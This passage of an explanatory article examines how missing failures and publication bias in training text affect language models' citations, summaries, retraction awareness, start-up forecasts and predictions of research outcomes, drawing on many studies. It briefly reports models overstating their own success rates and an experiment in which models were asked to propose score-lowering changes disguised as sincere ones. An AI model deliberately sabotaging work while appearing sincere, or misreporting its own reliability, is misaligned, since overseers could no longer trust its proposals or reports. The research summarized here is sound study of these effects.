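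The other texts survive because they state the claim in different words. For example, "zelotrine reduced depression scores more than placebo" and "patients who took zelotrine felt better than those on dummy pills" make much the same claim but have no two-word sequence in common, so software that looks for matching sequences would treat them as unrelated. Developers could try to match texts by meaning instead, but a filter strict enough to remove every restatement would also remove most textbooks.

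There is indirect evidence that differently worded mentions add up in a model's memory. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models (2026)* compares two predictors of whether Pythia, a third family of models with public training data, correctly answers a question about a person or thing: how often the exact name used in the question appears in the corpus, and how often the person or thing appears under any name. Both help, but the second predicts accuracy better when the question uses the standard name. The evidence is indirect because it concerns different names rather than whole reworded sentences.

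Removing duplicates probably does more to stop models from reciting texts word for word. Smith and colleagues cite Carlini and colleagues' finding that models memorise a passage more readily the more often it occurs in training. Removing near-duplicates could also delete corrections. A retracted article may differ from the original only by a notice and the word "retracted" in the title, so the software would treat them as duplicates and might keep the version without the notice.

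### What models cite and what they leave out

When models suggest references from memory, they favour works that are already highly cited. In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the introductions of 166 machine learning papers, hid which works were cited, and asked it to fill in the references. About 64% of its suggestions were real papers. Their median citation count was 1,326 higher than that of the works originally cited, and a gap remained after allowing for publication year, venue, title length and number of authors.

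A larger experiment covered 10,000 papers from across the sciences and humanities. *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (Algaba, Holst and colleagues, 2025) found that only about 43% of GPT-4o's suggested references matched a real work. Around 90% of the matches were among the 10% most cited works in their field and year, and over 60% were in the top 1%, more than twice the share among the papers' own references. The matching process could have exaggerated this preference, because a model is more likely to get the details of a famous paper right, so many of its attempts to cite obscure papers would have counted as nonexistent. But when the team compared the matches with an equal number of the most cited works in each paper's own reference list, the matches still had more citations.

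The models' preference for highly cited papers could make publication bias worse. Among the antidepressant trials that de Vries and colleagues examined, positive trials had received nearly three times as many citations as negative ones, so a reading list with this preference would probably favour positive trials too. These models had no database to search, and newer models have since replaced them. An assistant that searches a database might do better.

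Models also write derivative texts, many of which are less cautious than the originals. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles from ten models. They checked whether the summaries turned findings about the people studied into statements about people in general, past tense into present tense, or results into recommendations. In one trial, a diabetes drug controlled young patients' blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug an effective and safe treatment option.

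Peters and Chin-Yee found that when ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 summarized research, they broadened the conclusions in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and prompt. For full medical articles, the models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad conclusion that medical experts' summaries did. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies almost doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Summaries by Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts, so the problem isn't inevitable. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't check whether the broader conclusions were justified, and some may have been. But if people post such summaries online and developers train on them, later models will be trained on more texts that state the result without its limits.

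### Retractions and famous failures

When a journal retracts an article, the texts that repeat its findings stay in circulation. Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, collected passages from open-access biomedical articles that cited retracted papers. Of the 13,252 passages published after the year of retraction, only 722 (5.4%) mentioned the retraction. Another 28,439 were published before the year of retraction, so they couldn't have mentioned it. Across both groups, passages that don't mention the retraction outnumber those that do by about 57 to one, not far from the ratio of 67 to one in the zelotrine example.

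The evidence is mixed on whether retraction makes researchers cite an article less. Hsiao and Schneider mention a comparison over equal periods in which citations fell for 240 of 250 retracted articles. But *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted* found that about 30% of the cited articles received more citations after retraction than before.

Language models seem to recognise few retractions. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) tested three models on 161 articles that had attracted a lot of attention online and had been retracted before October 2023, well before the models' training ended. Given each article's title and abstract, GPT OSS 120B classified 82% as not retracted, Gemma 3 84%, and DeepSeek R1 88%. Even when the models identified a retraction, they often gave the wrong reason for it.

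However, the models' correct answers were not simply guesses. All three models identified the same 14 retracted articles, while independent guesses at the same rates would have produced less than one such match on average. They also wrongly called valid articles retracted less than 0.1% of the time. Many of the incorrect answers cited the lack of any sign of a retraction in the text provided, which suggests that they were based on the prompt and not on what the models had learned. A different prompt might have produced better answers. The models also had no internet access, and a search could have found the retraction notices.

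Corrections can also become widely known. Andrew Wakefield's paper in *The Lancet* linking the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism was partly retracted in 2004 and fully retracted in 2010. An earlier analysis cited by Hsiao and Schneider found that 38% of citations acknowledged the retraction between 2005 and 2010, rising to 72% between 2011 and 2018. If a model were trained on those later papers, most of the citations in its training text would mention the retraction. The wording of a correction still matters. When Mayne and colleagues trained models on a false story, warnings placed around the story had little effect, but the models did learn from sentences that directly denied it.

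A claim's fame can also make negative results about it easier to publish. Nissen and colleagues give the example of the hypothesis that animals with more symmetrical bodies mate more successfully. The first papers all reported strong effects, but negative results appeared more often once the idea was well established, probably because journal editors had begun to find them interesting. In many of Nissen and colleagues' simulations, far fewer false claims became accepted when negative results became easier to publish as belief in a claim grew.

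This helps mainly with claims that many people care about. Three quarters of the retracted papers in Hsiao and Schneider's data received six or fewer citations after the year of retraction, so a correction had little chance to spread. Repeated reports of a failure can also mislead a model in the other direction. If a scandal over one antidepressant produced 200 articles, a predictor that counted each article as a separate failure would become too pessimistic about similar drugs.

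## Success stories and the success rates that models give

Suppose 1,000 start-ups open in the same year and 100 of them succeed. People write 50 documents about each success and one about each failure. A corpus of these documents contains 5,000 about successful companies and 900 about failed ones. About 85% of the documents are about successes, though only 10% of the companies succeeded.

Every failure in this example left some text, so a careful reader could recover the true success rate by counting companies instead of documents. Survivorship bias is harder to correct when failures leave no text, as with many failed research experiments. If 600 of the 900 failed start-ups closed before anyone wrote about them, the documents cover only 100 successes and 300 failures, and counting companies gives a success rate of 25%. To find the other 600, the reader would need a list made before the outcomes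 were clear, such as an official register of companies.

A text predictor that learns only how often documents describe success can't tell vanished failures from thinly documented ones. If π is the true success rate and the average success gets k times as much text as the average failure, the odds that a random document concerns a success are

π/(1 − π) × k.

If every failure has one document, k is 50 and the odds that a document concerns a success are about 5.6 to one. If 600 of the failures have no documents, the average falls to a third of a document per failure, k rises to 150, and 94% of the documents concern successes.

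There is some evidence that real failures leave less text. In *VCBench*, Chen, Ternasky and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could identify company founders from career profiles without names. Their small-scale experiments suggested that models identify unsuccessful founders about a third as often as successful ones. Some of the models tested could search the web, so the difference may partly reflect what is online rather than what the models learned in training.

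### Dead funds and admired companies

Financial researchers have measured how much average investment returns are inflated when failed funds are left out. Fund companies tend to close funds that perform badly or merge them into better ones, so a database that lists only today's funds omits many of the bad results. Burton Malkiel's 1995 study of American share funds used records that included the funds that had disappeared. Over the decade to 1991, the surviving funds had returned about 1.4 percentage points a year more than all funds together. In *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (2002), Mark Carhart and colleagues found that the bias grows with the length of the period, because more funds have time to disappear. It was 0.07 points a year in one-year samples and about 1 point in samples longer than 15 years. Over 20 years, an extra point a year makes a large difference, since $10,000 grows to about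 $46,600 at 8% but only $38,700 at 7%.

Leaving out failures can also mislead people about what causes success. Jerker Denrell, a management scholar, made this argument in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003). Suppose that 100 firms spread their money over many products and each earns 5%. Another 100 firms bet everything on one product; half of them earn 25%, and the other half lose 15% and close. Both strategies return 5% on average. But among the firms still trading, the cautious ones earn 5% and the bold ones earn 25%, so boldness appears to cause success. Denrell argues that leaving out failures makes concentrated bets look better than diversified ones, and unreliable, uninformed practices look better than careful ones. A text predictor trained on profiles of the surviving firms would learn that bold firms earn more, because every bold firm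 in its training text did.

Writers also describe the same behaviour differently once they know how it turned out. In an interview with Stanford University's business school (Stanford GSB, 2004), Denrell said that people call a decision visionary if it works and reckless if it doesn't. These words give a text predictor a strong hint about the outcome. If a founder asks a model to assess her "visionary" plan, that word may raise the model's forecast, because writers mostly use it for plans that worked.

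Management bestsellers pick out the most successful of the surviving companies. Jim Collins selected 11 companies from 1,435 for *Good to Great* (2001) because their share prices had done exceptionally well. By the end of 2008, one of the 11, the electronics retailer Circuit City, had filed for bankruptcy, and the US government had taken control of another, the mortgage company Fannie Mae. Phil Rosenzweig's *The Halo Effect* (2007) examines how the companies praised in an earlier bestseller, *In Search of Excellence* (1982), performed afterwards. Within five years, profitability had fallen at 30 of the 35 companies for which he had data.

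Companies chosen for exceptional results tend to do worse afterwards even if they are well run, because of the winner's curse, so those declines don't prove that the companies had bad managers. But the praise stays in the corpus, along with the summaries and reviews of the books, mostly without any note of the later declines.

### Forecasts for real start-ups

A model that reproduced the frequencies in its corpus would give a start-up from the opening example an 85% chance of success, while one that had inferred the base rate would give it 10%. Researchers can test which of these a model behaves more like by asking it about real start-ups with known outcomes.

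*SSFF* (2024), which presents a forecasting system for investors, also tests GPT-4o on its own, using 50 start-ups of which 10 had succeeded. GPT-4o was given some information about the founders and a description of the company in under 100 words, and it predicted success for 47 of the 50. Its accuracy was 26%, whereas predicting failure every time would have scored 80%. *SSFF* suggests that GPT-4o relied too heavily on the founders' claims. If so, the error came from how the model interpreted the prompt, and training on a complete record of failures might not have prevented it.

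Chen and colleagues ran a much larger test and got very different results. They collected profiles of 9,000 founders, mostly of American companies, and removed names, places and dates so that models would have trouble recalling what had happened. A founder counted as successful only if the company had sold or gone public for more than $500 million, or had raised more than that from investors. About 1.9% of start-ups at this early stage do so well, but the researchers raised the share in their dataset to 9% to have enough successes to study. The share of founders that each model called successful follows from its published accuracy figures:

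| Model | Founders it called successful | Share of those who were |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 29% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2% | 38% |
| o3 | 1.5% | 42% |
| GPT-5 | 0.7% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.5% | 59% |

The share of founders that these models called successful ranged from half to one in 200, even though developers train the models on broadly similar web text. If they had all learned the same slant towards success, they should all have called too many founders successful. GPT-4o predicted success for 94% of the start-ups in one test and 5% of the founders in the other, presumably after training on much the same text. The two tests described the companies differently and probably defined success differently too.

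When only 9% of founders succeed, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will seldom find one who is more likely than not to do so, so a model that calls few founders successful isn't necessarily pessimistic. If a model calls a founder successful only when it puts the chance above 50%, and its probabilities are accurate, then at least half of its picks should succeed. The last column of the table shows that only GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 achieved this. The other seven models overestimated the chances of the founders they picked, unless they were picking the best prospects rather than those with a chance above 50%.

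Survivorship can also inflate a model's score on a forecasting test. When Chen and colleagues hid only the founders' names and left the other details in, the share of successful founders that o3 identified rose from 7% to 21%. They suspect o3 recognised many of them. Models have more information about successful founders, so a model that predicts success for anyone it recognises will tend to score better, even if it can't judge a business.

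### Optimism before and after post-training

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tried to measure optimism without using known outcomes. They wrote 60 short scenarios on subjects such as exams, product launches, exercise routines and public policies. For each one they asked 16 models how likely success was and, separately, how likely failure was. Their score, which they call skew, comes to

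P(success) + P(failure) − 100,

with both probabilities in percent. A consistent model would score zero. Fourteen models scored between 4.2 and 16.6, and Cho and Koshiyama call them optimistic. They call the other two pessimistic: Claude Opus 4.6, which scored −5.1, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored −7.7.

These labels are misleading, because the score doesn't change if the two answers trade places. A model that gives success 75% and failure 35% scores 10. A model that gives success 35% and failure 75% also scores 10, though it plainly expects failure. Cho and Koshiyama report the average answers of six models in a smaller run:

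| Model | Success | Failure | Skew | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57% | 56% | +13 | Optimistic |
| GPT-5.4 | 54% | 56% | +10 | Optimistic |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50% | 56% | +6 | Optimistic |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 54% | 51% | +5 | Optimistic |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48% | 56% | +4 | Optimistic |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43% | 49% | −8 | Pessimistic |

Three of the five "optimistic" models rated failure as more likely than success. A positive skew shows only that a model's estimates for success and failure add up to more than 100%, perhaps because it tends to agree with whatever the question suggests. Since the scenarios are invented, nobody can check whether 48% was too high or too low.

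The second part of the study is more useful, at least in its design. Cho and Koshiyama compared 11 base models, which are text predictors before post-training, with their chat versions. A bias that comes from the corpus should already be present in the base model.

Six of the base models had a positive skew and five had a negative one. Post-training lowered the skew in all five pairs from Alibaba's Qwen family and raised it in all four from Meta's Llama family, by between 15 and 41 points. It rose from −17.5 to +36 in Gemma 2, a small model from Google. Among the 16 chat models, the subject of a scenario explained under 4% of the variation in skew, while the choice of model explained 35%. If the amount of text about success and failure in each subject determined the answers, the subject should have explained more of the variation.

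So a chat model's skew is very weak evidence about its corpus. But because skew doesn't measure optimism, the comparison can't rule out that the base models had learned to expect too much success. Roughly 40% of the answers from the two larger Llama base models were also unusable, as were almost 90% of those from the Mistral one. Giving the same pairs of models real start-ups with known outcomes would be a better test of whether the corpus makes them too optimistic.

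### Models' forecasts of their own work

Language models also overestimate their own chance of completing tasks, though survivorship in the corpus isn't needed to explain this. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 programming tasks, then had them try. Every model overestimated its success rate.

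In another experiment, researchers offered each model nine programming jobs in a row. A job paid a dollar if the model succeeded and cost it a dollar if it failed, and they chose the jobs so that the model had a 50% chance of succeeding at each. The results of earlier jobs stayed in the prompt. Claude Sonnet 3.5 soon began turning down about half of the jobs, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost nothing. By the end, every model still estimated its average chance of success at over 50%.

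This experiment is good evidence that missing failures don't fully explain the models' overconfidence, because the models remained overconfident even with their own failures in context, in the right proportion. Barkan and colleagues also found that on longer programming tasks, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

The same optimism appears in estimates of the resources a task will take. *BAGEN* (2026) asked agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps, how much of their budget they would still need. In all 20 combinations of model and task, the agents guessed too low more often than too high. Weaker models were the most optimistic, possibly because whatever makes a model bad at a task also makes it bad at noticing the difficulties.

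Models err in the other direction when they estimate how long their own tasks will take. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, found that models overestimated these times by a factor of four to seven, predicting minutes for work that took seconds. They seem to give the time a person would need, probably because the corpus records how fast people work. This error has nothing to do with failures missing from the corpus.

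The planning fallacy is people's tendency to underestimate how long a project will take, even when similar projects have run late before. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) tests for it by asking a model to allocate time to a project, then asking again with figures on how far similar projects overran. The test measures whether the model adjusts its estimate, but not whether the first estimate was too short, because it doesn't use real completion times. Researchers would need the original plans and final dates for a set of projects that includes abandoned ones.

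### When failure gets more text

For some subjects, a failure gets more coverage than a success. Newspapers seldom report that a plane landed safely, but a crash leads to news coverage, an official investigation, lawsuits and documentaries. Suppose one flight in a million crashes, and people write 10,000 documents about the crash but only one document for every 1,000 safe flights. Documents about the crash would then outnumber those about safe flights by ten to one. In the earlier formula, k is far below 1. A model that relied on document counts would estimate that most flights crash. In practice, a model can repeat the accident statistics that aviation authorities publish and journalists often quote.

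Business failures can attract plenty of writing too. People have written far more about Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, than about most profitable companies. Bankruptcies produce court filings, and software engineers publish post-mortems on what went wrong and why. A model could therefore overestimate the success rate of restaurants and underestimate that of nuclear power stations, and a researcher who averaged its errors over both might find no bias.

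The failures that people write about are also unusual. Enron collapsed after an accounting fraud, while an ordinary start-up closes because it runs out of money or never finds enough customers. A corpus can contain a lot about failure and still give the wrong idea of why companies fail. A founder who asks a model what could go wrong may hear too much about scandals and too little about weak sales.

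### Asking for a reference class

Forecasters often begin with a reference class, a set of similar cases with known outcomes. They take the share that succeeded as a first estimate, then adjust it for whatever is special about the case at hand. Asking a model for a reference class can work well when somebody has counted the cases and published the result, because the model then has to reproduce only one number and the volume of success stories matters less.

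But "the success rate of start-ups" can refer to several different numbers. About half of new American businesses survive for five years, according to government statistics. Of the early-stage companies that Chen and colleagues considered, 1.9% reached a value in the hundreds of millions. *PHBench* (Ihlamur, Griffin and Chen, 2026) covers 67,292 launches featured on Product Hunt, a website where companies present new products. Only 0.78% led within 18 months to a Series A, usually a company's first large round of venture capital. The popular saying that nine in ten start-ups fail matches none of these figures. If a user doesn't specify what counts as success, over what period and among which companies, the model may give a figure that correctly answers a different question.

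Models stick closely to a base rate if the prompt contains one. When a scenario in *OptimismBench* stated the success rate, all the models tested repeated it. Ihlamur and colleagues told three Gemini models the 0.78% figure and asked them to assess individual launches from numbers such as votes and comments. The models' average forecasts were between 0.5% and 1.3%, but all three were worse than logistic regression, a standard statistical method, at ranking the launches by their chance of success.

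Details in a prompt can also change a forecast considerably. Cho and Koshiyama added one favourable or unfavourable sentence to their scenarios, for example that a founder had ten years of experience in the industry or had never run a start-up. Forecasts for the two versions differed by about 20 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Experience may well matter that much, but a founder describing her own company will mostly supply favourable details.

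Published base rates also have gaps. Ihlamur and colleagues looked up each company in Crunchbase, a database of company funding, and counted a launch as unsuccessful if they found no match. About 80% of the launches with working websites had no match. Crunchbase is less complete for companies outside the United States, and some of the unmatched companies must have raised money. The count therefore missed some successes, and the true rate is probably above 0.78%.

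Telling a model to think about base rates seems to do little to improve its forecasts. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) reports on dozens of prompts, including one that told models to start from the base rate and another that told them to consider several reference classes. Neither made forecasts significantly more accurate. Such prompts add no new information, so the model still has to recall the rate or estimate it.

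Models' own estimates of such figures are often poor. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models for population statistics, such as how common a disease is. The models did well on subjects that people often discuss and badly on specialised health data. The ranges they gave should have contained the true value 95% of the time, but contained it only 9% to 44% of the time. In *OpenEstimate* (2025), models' estimates of real-world quantities beat an estimate based on five randomly drawn cases only about 40% to 70% of the time. Five cases are very few. If 10% of start-ups succeed, five random ones will include no successes 59% of the time.

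When nobody has published a base rate, asking the model to list ten similar companies and count how many succeeded can reintroduce survivorship bias. If the model recalled companies from the opening example in proportion to the text about them, eight or nine of the ten would be successes. A better method is to start with a list that predates the outcomes, such as every company that one investor funded in a given year, and look up what became of each. For a new kind of company there may be no such list, and any estimate should come with a wide range. Hobor and colleagues' results suggest that the range a model gives will probably be too narrow.

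## Missing failures in machine learning research and the judgment of AI research assistants

Machine learning researchers now use language models to suggest and run experiments. In a typical paper, researchers propose a new method and report that it beat an older one, called the baseline, on a benchmark, which is a standard set of test problems. They seldom mention the ideas they abandoned, the training runs that failed, or how little time they spent tuning the baseline by trying different settings, such as how quickly a model adjusts its internal numbers during training.

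These omissions can make a new method look better than the baseline when it isn't. Suppose the two are equally good, and each score varies by chance with a standard deviation of half a point. A researcher runs the baseline once, runs the new method with 20 settings that make no real difference, and reports the best score. On average, the new method will score about 0.9 points higher. If the researcher also ran the baseline 20 times and reported its best score, the average difference would be zero. Both scores in the paper are accurate, but a text predictor trained on it would learn that the new method works better.

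### Weak baselines in fluid dynamics

McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, measured this problem in one small field. Engineers simulate air, water and other fluids by solving partial differential equations, which describe how quantities such as pressure change across space and time. Standard solvers can be slow, so researchers have trained neural networks to solve the equations faster. They found 82 articles that compared the speed of such a network with that of a standard solver. Of these, 76 (93%) claimed that the network was faster, four that it was slower, and two that the results were similar or mixed.

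McGreivy and Hakim judged that 60 of the 76 claimed wins (79%) relied on a weak baseline. Many authors compared a fast but rough network with a slow but precise solver. A standard solver could also run hundreds of times faster if it were allowed to be less accurate, for example by using a coarser grid, so a fair comparison of speed requires equal accuracy. Other authors chose a standard solver that was known to be inefficient for the equation in question.

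McGreivy and Hakim then used stronger baselines to repeat the comparisons from ten of the articles, and the standard solver beat the network in seven of them. One network's thousandfold advantage shrank to sevenfold. Another, supposedly two or three times faster than the standard method, was about a thousand times slower than a better one. The pair mostly chose highly cited articles on simple problems, so the other claims might hold up better. But other writers repeat the most cited claims most often, and McGreivy and Hakim judged that nine of the ten most cited articles had weak baselines.

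McGreivy and Hakim also examined how researchers handle an unfavourable comparison. They took a random sample of 60 articles that used physics-informed neural networks, a popular type of solver known to be much slower than standard methods on these problems, and assumed that the researchers knew about the disadvantage. Only 8% of the abstracts compared the network's speed with that of a standard solver, against 80% of the abstracts for the 76 claimed wins. Of the 60 articles, 88% did not make the comparison anywhere. The studies themselves aren't missing, since all 60 articles were published, but a text predictor trained on both groups would learn from text in which the network nearly always wins when speed comes up.

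In a random sample from the wider literature on solving such equations with machine learning, 232 abstracts mentioned experimental results. Of these, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both positive and negative results, and none mentioned only negative results. McGreivy and Hakim accept that this is evidence of biased reporting but doesn't prove it. They also relied on their own judgment of the baselines, and other branches of machine learning may have fairer comparisons.

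A careful reader can spot some weak baselines. In three articles, the abstract compared the new method with a weak baseline, while the results section or appendix used a stronger one. A model trained on the full text could learn to distrust those abstracts. More often, the reader would have to know which solver is fastest for a given equation to spot the weak baseline. McGreivy and Hakim say that even experienced specialists find this hard to predict, so a model probably can't learn it from the articles alone.

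### Where researchers publish failures

A few workshops and conferences invite papers about failures, including the workshop series *I Can't Believe It's Not Better* (ICBINB). In 2025, ICBINB accepted two-page "tiny papers" that only had to describe a problem someone had tackled with deep learning and the negative outcome. For 2026, it asked for negative results about language models, partly to stop other teams from repeating unproductive work. The series continues in December with a NeurIPS workshop on failures of AI in biology.

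The Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP accepts papers of up to four pages on natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. This year its organisers planned to ask authors to name the earlier work that had reported the positive result, so that both sides could discuss it together. This could also help a language model, because a paper that names the claim it contradicts is more useful than a general warning about the field. The *Replications and Negative Results (RENE)* track at ICPC, a software engineering conference, comes closest to supplying what ordinary papers leave out. It invites researchers who have published a working solution to write up the attempts that failed before it.

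Readers can't tell from these papers how often ideas fail, because organisers look for failures that are surprising or instructive. The papers are also a small part of the literature. Lee notes that one conference, ICLR, received nearly 20,000 submissions for 2026. Some efforts to publish failures also don't last. *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) mentions a special issue on unexpected results that a data-mining journal published in 2011 and never followed up.

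### Choosing between two ideas

If the literature leaves out most failures, a model trained on it may be bad at judging which ideas will work. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pairs of ideas from the same conference paper, such as two ways of making a chatbot break its rules. Models read a description of both ideas and predicted which had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks. Each of the 1,585 test pairs included at least one idea published after the models' training data ended.

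Wen and colleagues asked about each pair of ideas twice, with the order switched, and counted the answer as wrong if the model's choice changed. GPT-4.1 got 51.9% right, and they conclude that ordinary models do no better than guessing. But a model that guessed at random each time would score 25% under this rule. A score of 52% could come from a model that chose the same idea both times for 70% of the pairs and was right on three quarters of those. Such a model would have some ability to predict which ideas work, but its choices would often depend on the order.

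Training made a big difference. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers, and the resulting system got 77% right. On 45 of the harder pairs, all about language processing, it got 64.4% right, while the majority vote of five specialists got 48.9%. The difference is only seven pairs and could be due to chance.

The search tool's effect also depended on how much of each paper the summaries covered. Without the tool, untrained GPT-4.1 scored 42% on a set of 600 pairs. With summaries of only the abstracts of related papers, it scored 38.8% and leaned towards older ideas. With summaries of whole papers, it scored 53%. Wen and colleagues point out that the full text contains details that abstracts omit, such as what happened when researchers removed one part of a method.

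The test pairs came from published papers, so the answer counted as correct was whichever idea the authors had reported as better. If properly tuning the baseline would reverse a fifth of those results, a system that picked the reported winner 77% of the time would pick the real winner about 66% of the time, assuming its mistakes were unrelated to which results were wrong. A system might also learn that the new idea in a paper usually wins. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found that accuracy was about the same when the older idea had won.

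They also tested the system on 35 unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out for another study, some of them suggested by an AI system. It chose correctly 63.6% of the time, well below 77% but almost the same as its score on the 45 published pairs about language processing. The drop may therefore reflect the subject rather than the lack of a publication filter. The test is small, but it suggests that the system learned more than how to predict what gets published.

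Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, got a similar result with a much smaller model. They built 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards, which rank published methods by their benchmark scores. After training on most of these pairs, a model with 8 billion parameters chose the higher-scoring method 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. A version trained to explain its choices scored 71.35%. Leaderboards usually compare results from different papers, so some methods may have won because their authors tuned them longer. Leaderboards also omit ideas that researchers abandoned before writing a paper.

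Neither study measured whether models are too optimistic. One idea in each pair has to win, even if both are useless, so a model that rated every idea as likely to succeed could still score 100%.

### Predicting the size of an improvement

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked models to predict experiments' numerical scores. They started with working solutions to eight past contests from Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions. Three models proposed 288 changes to these solutions in total, wrote the code and ran it. Five models then read the original code, its score, the proposed change and the new code, and predicted the new score. Bansal and colleagues analysed 269 changes after leaving out failed runs and unusable predictions.

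To compare tasks, they divided each change in score by the standard deviation of all the changes on that task. They plotted the predicted changes against the actual ones and fitted a straight line. R² is the share of the variation in the predictions that the actual changes account for. The slope is the average increase in the predicted change when the actual change is one unit larger.

| Model | R² | Slope of predicted on actual change | Slope of actual on predicted change |
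|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.62 |

The first two columns of numbers are from Bansal and colleagues. All the slopes in the second are below 1, and they conclude that the models underestimate how much an idea will change the score. The last column isn't in their paper and leads to a different conclusion. It is simple arithmetic on their figures, because the two slopes for any set of points multiply to give R²:

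slope of actual on predicted = R² / slope of predicted on actual.

For Opus 5.5 this ratio is 0.49/0.61, or about 0.8. When the model predicted a change of 1 unit, the actual change was about 0.8 units on average. Outcomes were smaller than predicted for all five models.

Both slopes are correct, but they measure different things. Among the changes that turned out to have large effects, the models' predictions were too small on average. This would happen even with ideal forecasts, since some of those changes were lucky or had advantages that nobody could have foreseen. If a forecaster's predictions were right on average at every predicted value, the slope of actual on predicted changes would be 1, and the slope in Bansal and colleagues' plot would equal R². For a forecaster as accurate as Opus 5.5, the slope in the plot would then be 0.49. The observed slope was 0.61, so the predictions were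 too spread out for their accuracy.

Bansal and colleagues ran each change only once, so the measured effects include some random variation from training. This variation flattens the line in their plot but doesn't systematically change the slope of actual on predicted changes. Someone deciding which experiments to run has only the predictions, and should shrink Opus 5.5's by about a fifth. GPT-4's predictions needed a much larger correction in the survey experiments, where they were around twice the real effects.

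The overestimate applied to predicted losses as well as predicted gains, so it isn't optimism. In half of the cases, Bansal and colleagues had asked the models to propose changes that would lower the score but look like sincere proposals. This balanced the outcomes, so the experiment didn't test whether the models can accurately estimate how often ordinary ideas succeed. The researchers also reminded the models, in the instructions for the predictions, that changes sometimes make the score worse.

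For the other half of the proposals, the models were asked to improve the score. Fable 5.1 succeeded 88% of the time, GPT-6 Astra 62% and Kimi K3 52%. A test of optimism would compare these rates with the share of the same ideas that each model predicted would help, but the published predictions don't separate the two halves. Bansal and colleagues checked whether models favoured their own ideas and found no sign of it.

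Opus 5.5 predicted correctly whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the changes, and Kimi K3 for 69%. Accuracy varied a great deal between tasks. Opus 5.5's R² was 0.94 for detecting abusive comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds. In one of the dog-breed experiments, GPT-6 Astra proposed a tenfold stronger penalty on large values in part of the model, predicting that it would hurt performance. Opus 5.5 also predicted a fall, of 1.29 units, but the score rose by 1.00. People have also discussed old Kaggle contests at length online, so the models may have memorized what worked for some of them.

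### What records of past experiments add

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, gave a model the kind of record that papers leave out. They collected 2,653 experiments on training or running language models, in nine groups that each shared a starting set-up. Each record described a change to the set-up and how much it helped or hurt. They then asked Claude Opus 5 to predict the effects of other changes, with and without these records in the prompt.

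Wang and colleagues measured accuracy by rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts the experiments in the right order and 0 if its order is unrelated to the results. With records from the same group, the average rank correlation rose from 0.506 to 0.774 across five groups. Records from other groups helped less, raising it from 0.628 to 0.729 in a separate test. In one group, they tried 13 models, and the worst one with records (0.638) did better than the best one without them (0.621). Telling a model to reason for longer improved its predictions far less than giving it records.

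One of the study's examples shows how a set of mostly successful experiments can mislead. Muon is a method for adjusting a model's internal numbers during training. In other groups, most changes similar to one variant of Muon had helped, so a simple program that averaged the results of the most similar experiments predicted that the variant would improve a model called Nanochat by 0.018 on the study's scale. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made it worse by 0.036. Opus 5 had predicted that the variant would make it worse by 0.035 without seeing any records, presumably because it took the existing set-up into account.

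These results don't show how much of the benefit came from the failures. The records also gave details of the set-ups and typical effect sizes, which would be useful even if every experiment had succeeded. Lee's proposed comparison of prompts with and without failures would help settle this.

Chemistry offers a more direct test. In *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025) started with a model trained on reactions from US patents, which are mostly successful, and tried to make it predict the products of one type of reaction. Further training on only 22 successful examples left its accuracy at 54.9%. They then used 748 failures as well, by training a second program to tell successes from failures and rewarding the model for predictions that looked like successes. Accuracy rose to 58.6%.

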